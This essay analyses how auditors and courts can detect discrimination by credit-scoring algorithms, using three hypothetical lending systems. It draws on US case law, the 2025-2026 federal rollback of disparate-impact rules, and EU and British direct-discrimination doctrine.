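An average error of 2.7 points hides a 45-point gap because all of the error falls on people near the cutoff. A straight-line regression on the same scores shows a gap of 29 points, but only because a line fits a cutoff rule badly. The sensitivity bounds would help here because, with ε set at 2.7 points or more, their range must include the 46-point gap that the same regression shows with the true risks.

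### Disparate treatment without a double standard

System 2 passes every test based on risk. It applies one cutoff to accurate estimates, and the 0.6-point difference in repayment rates is well within what chance would produce. Yet changing the group on a type 2 file always changes the decision.

The 200 group A applicants whom System 2 refused have the clearest complaint, because it approved 400 people with identical files. An auditor looking only for harm to group B could easily miss the refused applicants. System 2 is arguably fairer to group B than System 1, since it makes three times as many loans to that group. It also earns the lender another $20,000, or $50 on each of the 400 extra loans. If the groups are races or sexes, the federal credit rules still forbid this difference in treatment.

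### Identical records, different motives

No test of decisions or repayments can distinguish System 3 from System 1, because their records are the same. Changing the group on a file doesn't distinguish them either. The evidence is in the version history, the tests staff ran before and after removing the rent records, and what they wrote to each other about the removal.

If an auditor finds the earlier version and restores the rent records, approvals for group B rise from 200 to 600 and expected profit rises by $20,000. The lender would then need to explain why the records were removed, but the reason may be innocent. The records may have been expensive or full of errors, or their supplier may have stopped providing them.

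To detect open use of the attribute, an auditor should therefore rely on the input list and the altered files, which give the right answer for both System 1 and System 2. Outcome tests and risk-adjusted regression are poor substitutes because they flag the system that ignores group membership and clear the one that uses it. In a disparate treatment case, they are mainly useful for deciding where to look for something like the engineer's decision.

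### Statistics as evidence of purpose

American courts accept statistics as evidence of intent, but rarely find them sufficient on their own. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., challenged a written test that they failed more often than white applicants. The Supreme Court held that a neutral policy that affects one race more than another violates the Constitution only if it has a discriminatory purpose.

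A disparity can help prove that purpose. Even the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that opposes liability for effects alone, accepts that unequal results may be evidence of motive. The strength of that evidence depends partly on the reason the decision maker gives for the policy. In *Arlington Heights* (1977), the Court listed other evidence to examine, including the events leading up to a decision, departures from the usual procedure and what the decision makers said at the time. For System 3, that would be the change log, any skipped review and the engineer's messages.

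Courts can accept an incomplete regression as evidence of discrimination. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), Black employees of North Carolina's agricultural extension service relied on salary regressions that controlled for education, length of service and job title. A lower court had rejected the regressions because they left out other factors. The Supreme Court said that a missing variable normally affects how much weight a regression deserves, not whether a court may consider it. The employees had to show that discrimination was more likely than not, which is a lower standard than scientific certainty.

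In *Floyd*, the 2013 ruling against New York's police, the judge accepted regressions showing more stops in areas with more Black and Hispanic residents, even after controls for crime and other factors. The evidence included a version of the outcome test, in which the odds that a stop led to further enforcement action were 8% lower for Black people than for white people. But the judge also relied on testimony and the department's own conduct, and found that senior officials had been deliberately indifferent to discrimination by their officers.

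In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court refused to infer a discriminatory purpose in one defendant's case from statistics alone. The Court assumed that a study of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases was valid, including its finding that killers of white victims were more likely to be sentenced to death. It rejected the inference partly because a different jury decides each case. That reasoning has less force against software, since a single system makes all the decisions. But a pattern in those decisions reveals only the system's rule, so it can't distinguish System 1 from System 3, which have the same rule.

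Gaebler and Goel acknowledge that their definition of discrimination doesn't distinguish intentional from unintentional behaviour. Their example is a bank that applies one cutoff to everyone but consistently underestimates how often one group repays, much as System 1 does with type 2 files. They still hold that results like theirs can strengthen claims of disparate treatment as well as disparate impact.

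Failing the test makes deliberate discrimination more likely if deliberate discriminators fail it more often than other lenders do. Suppose 100 of 1,000 lenders discriminate deliberately. The robust test flags 60 of those 100, and 180 of the other 900, which have problems like System 1's. A flagged lender then has a 60 in 240 chance of being a deliberate discriminator. The result raises the probability from 10% to 25%, which is useful but well short of "more likely than not".

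Suppose the auditor also finds an internal message of a kind that is ten times as common at lenders that discriminate deliberately as at those that don't. If the message and the test result are independent evidence, the odds of deliberate discrimination rise from 1:3 to 10:3, a probability of about 77%. These invented numbers illustrate why Jung and colleagues treat a regression as only a first step towards proving a discriminatory motive.

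### Keeping a system after learning about the gap

Suppose the auditor tells the lender that System 1 refuses 400 reliable applicants from group B, and the lender keeps using the system. Whether this turns an accident into disparate treatment depends on why the lender keeps using it.

The leading case is *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave military veterans priority for civil service jobs, and nearly all veterans were men. Legislators must have known that women would lose out. The Supreme Court upheld the law because a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy at least partly "because of" its effect on the group, not merely in spite of it. Under that standard, a lender that keeps System 1 because better data would cost too much is not acting with a discriminatory purpose.

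*Floyd* is different because officials there tolerated discrimination by their own officers, not just an unwelcome side effect. If the lender's managers learned what the engineer behind System 3 had done and left the system running, they would be in a much weaker position than managers who had only seen a gap.

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that a strong inference of discrimination is permissible when an employer rejects an equally effective alternative that would affect the group less. If the alternative has no downside, it is more likely that the employer chose its policy because of its effect on the group.

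In the example, using rent records would bring in another $20,000 from 2,000 applicants. If the records cost $15 per applicant, or $30,000 in all, the lender has a good reason not to use them. If they are free, a refusal is hard to explain on business grounds. The search for a better policy, which comes from disparate-impact law, can therefore also produce evidence of intent. The auditor would have to show that the lender knew about the alternative, and even then the lender may have kept its old policy out of inertia.

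Under the same opinion, a neutral change made to alter the racial balance is also intentional discrimination against the group that loses by it. On that view, a lender may safely add rent records because they predict repayment, but not because they would help group B. No group A applicant in the example would lose a loan, so it is unclear who could complain. But if the lender could make only 1,000 loans, some group A applicants would lose theirs to group B applicants.

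Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing their hiring tools for unintentional bias. A firm that stops testing avoids a written record of a disparity, but it also loses its best chance of discovering that a vendor's model works like System 2, which is illegal whether or not the firm knows about it.

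### When the targeted group is still ahead

The Supreme Court is about to consider a case that bears directly on systems like System 3. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) reports that parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, say their school district designed a race-neutral admissions policy to disadvantage Asian American children. After the district began considering the poverty level of each applicant's school, the Asian American share of students at its selective schools fell. Under a later version of the policy, pupils at more affluent schools need higher test scores to enter an admissions lottery.

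Lower courts dismissed the lawsuit because Asian American students were not underrepresented relative to the applicant pool. On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a group that claims to be the target of a neutral policy must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination.

Suppose, in a variation on System 3, that the original software approved 90% of group B and 80% of group A, and the engineer deliberately cut group B's rate to 82%. Group B's rate is still higher than group A's, so its claim would probably fail under the lower courts' approach. The robust outcome test would also miss the discrimination, because it can't indicate a double standard against a group with the higher approval rate. Only a comparison with the old version reveals the 8-point loss, so an auditor should ask the lender to preserve earlier models and the data that staff used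 to test them.

A ruling for the parents would make that comparison more useful in court. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the decision could also affect how courts use disparate impact evidence in employment cases.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

For decades, an auditor who found a large unjustified gap but no evidence of intent could still support a disparate-impact claim. Federal agencies have now largely stopped bringing such claims. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. That December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal funds without taking public comment, according to Bains, a civil rights lawyer who worked in the Biden White House.

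Other agencies followed in 2026. The Transportation Department dropped part of its civil rights regulations in June (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases in August (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

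In credit, the CFPB issued the rule mentioned at the start in April 2026, effective July 21. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not agree with the bureau's reading of the statute. The bureau had already changed its own practice. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that it told Congress it was concentrating on direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Direct evidence includes a race field in the input list or a message in which an engineer explains why the rent records were removed, but not a 45-point gap at equal risk.

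In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the main federal agency for employment discrimination, that its hiring guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results without regard to likely intent. In October, the commission asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

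The opinion would keep disparate-impact claims under Title VII, the federal employment discrimination law, but only to expose probable intent. It sets three conditions.

1. An employer needs only a rational business reason for the practice, and ordinary requirements such as aptitude tests count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise.
2. The plaintiff must show that the particular practice caused the disparity.
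3. The plaintiff must also identify an alternative that causes less disparity and serves the employer equally well.

These conditions would change which audit results matter. If any rational reason is enough, an employer with software like System 1 could concede a 45-point gap and still win, because predicting performance from the available data is rational. The plaintiff's best evidence would be that the employer could have used a better model.

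The opinion takes this approach from *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases that support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Court has not extended that limit to employment. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion neither amends the statute nor ends private and state-law claims. The law firm Epstein Becker Green adds that the opinion binds only the EEOC. A later administration could also reverse it.

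An analysis on the legal news site Mondaq advises lenders to keep testing for disparate impact, because they can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and under many state laws. Jung and colleagues name Illinois and California as states with broader laws than the federal ones. A 2024 amendment in Illinois covers employers' use of AI that has a discriminatory effect and forbids them to use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, after alleging that its underwriting model had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants.

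These state laws face a challenge too. Bains reports that a second executive order, in December 2025, directed federal agencies to argue that existing federal law overrides state regulation of AI. Bains calls the order's legal theories far-fetched.

### Should the law judge inputs or results?

Legal scholars disagree about which of the three systems should be the law's main concern. Talia Gillis argues in *The Input Fallacy* (2022) that regulators rely too much on controlling a credit model's inputs. Other variables can reconstruct a missing attribute, and removing inputs may leave disparities unchanged or make them worse. Gillis proposes that regulators run the model on a test population and examine the results.

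System 1 supports this criticism, since excluding group membership deprived group B of 400 good loans. But a regulator who looked only at results could not tell System 1 from System 3, and might prefer System 2 to both. When someone uses the attribute openly, inputs remain better evidence of disparate treatment than results.

Others have doubted that existing law can handle software. The legal scholar Pauline Kim wrote in 2017 that disparate-impact doctrine was a poor fit for data-driven hiring. But Yunsieg Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that the doctrine suits algorithms better than people, for three reasons.

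- *Consistency.* An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, so a disparity is easier to measure.
- *Replicability.* Anyone with access can rerun it, change an input or test an alternative.
- *Flatness.* It is a single process, without the mixture of moods, habits and motives behind a manager's decision.

Courts have considered whether a single policy produced the decisions when ruling on whether plaintiffs can sue together. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court would not let 1.5 million women sue together because their claims depended on the separate decisions of thousands of managers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in 2025 gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action by job applicants and described the company's AI recommendation system as a unified policy.

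Kim and Eisler blame the shortage of successful lawsuits on missing information. Rejected applicants often don't know that software assessed them, and they see only their own result. The proposed solutions are to let testers with fictitious profiles sue, to make firms report outcomes by group, and to give regulators a right to aggregate results.

Their case is strongest for the first stage of a lawsuit, where the plaintiff has to show a disparity. Showing a disparity doesn't separate good systems from bad ones, since all three systems in the example approve group B much less often than group A. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* explains that a disparity only obliges the employer to justify the practice. Llama-3.1-8B gave differing answers to matched résumés, which suggests that consistency also has limits in practice.

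Replicability helps auditors detect disparate treatment, because testers with matched profiles would catch System 2 quickly. Flatness helps much less, because rerunning the software will not reveal the purposes of the people who built or kept it.

In the related political debate, Bains considers disparate treatment law inadequate for AI, because developers seldom set out to discriminate and the systems are often too secret or complex to examine. The Office of Legal Counsel replies, in effect, that holding employers liable for results pushes them to make decisions by race. Its example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better on it.

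Kim and Eisler seem too optimistic in thinking that software reduces this danger because its outputs can be measured. A developer who can measure a gap precisely can also adjust a model until the gap reaches a chosen size, and if the adjustment uses race, the remedy is disparate treatment too.

### Direct discrimination in the European Union and Britain

European law has a similar pair of concepts but gives motive a smaller role, since direct discrimination does not require a wish to harm anyone. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, and indirect discrimination as a neutral practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. Britain's Equality Act 2010 makes much the same distinction.

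Motive matters little to a finding of direct discrimination, as the British case *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990) shows. The council let people of state pension age swim free at its pool. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The council wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords found direct sex discrimination because the man would have swum free had he been a woman.

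Accurate prediction is not a defence either. In the *Test-Achats* case (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers set different premiums for men and women based on actuarial data. Using System 2 would therefore be direct discrimination if its groups were races or sexes, even though it predicts repayment correctly.

The Court of Justice also considered a practice close to redlining in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, supposedly to prevent tampering, and at normal height elsewhere. The Court held that this could be direct discrimination if the company did it for reasons connected with the residents' ethnic origin, even though it affected everyone in the district. System 3 fits that description because the engineer had a non-neutral reason for a rule that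 is neutral on its face.

System 1 would more naturally raise a question of indirect discrimination. The lender would have to show that its rule was a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim, and comparing people with equal risk would provide useful evidence. The boundary between direct and indirect discrimination is disputed. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that more automated systems commit direct discrimination than lawyers usually assume, for instance when a model relies on a variable that is inseparable from a protected attribute.

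Statistics also carry more weight in the EU and Britain than in an American constitutional case, because once claimants establish facts from which a court could presume discrimination, the other side has to prove that there was none. If an audit result were enough to shift the burden of proof, the lender with System 1 could answer a charge of direct discrimination with its input list and development records, while the lender with System 3 would have to explain why the rent records disappeared.
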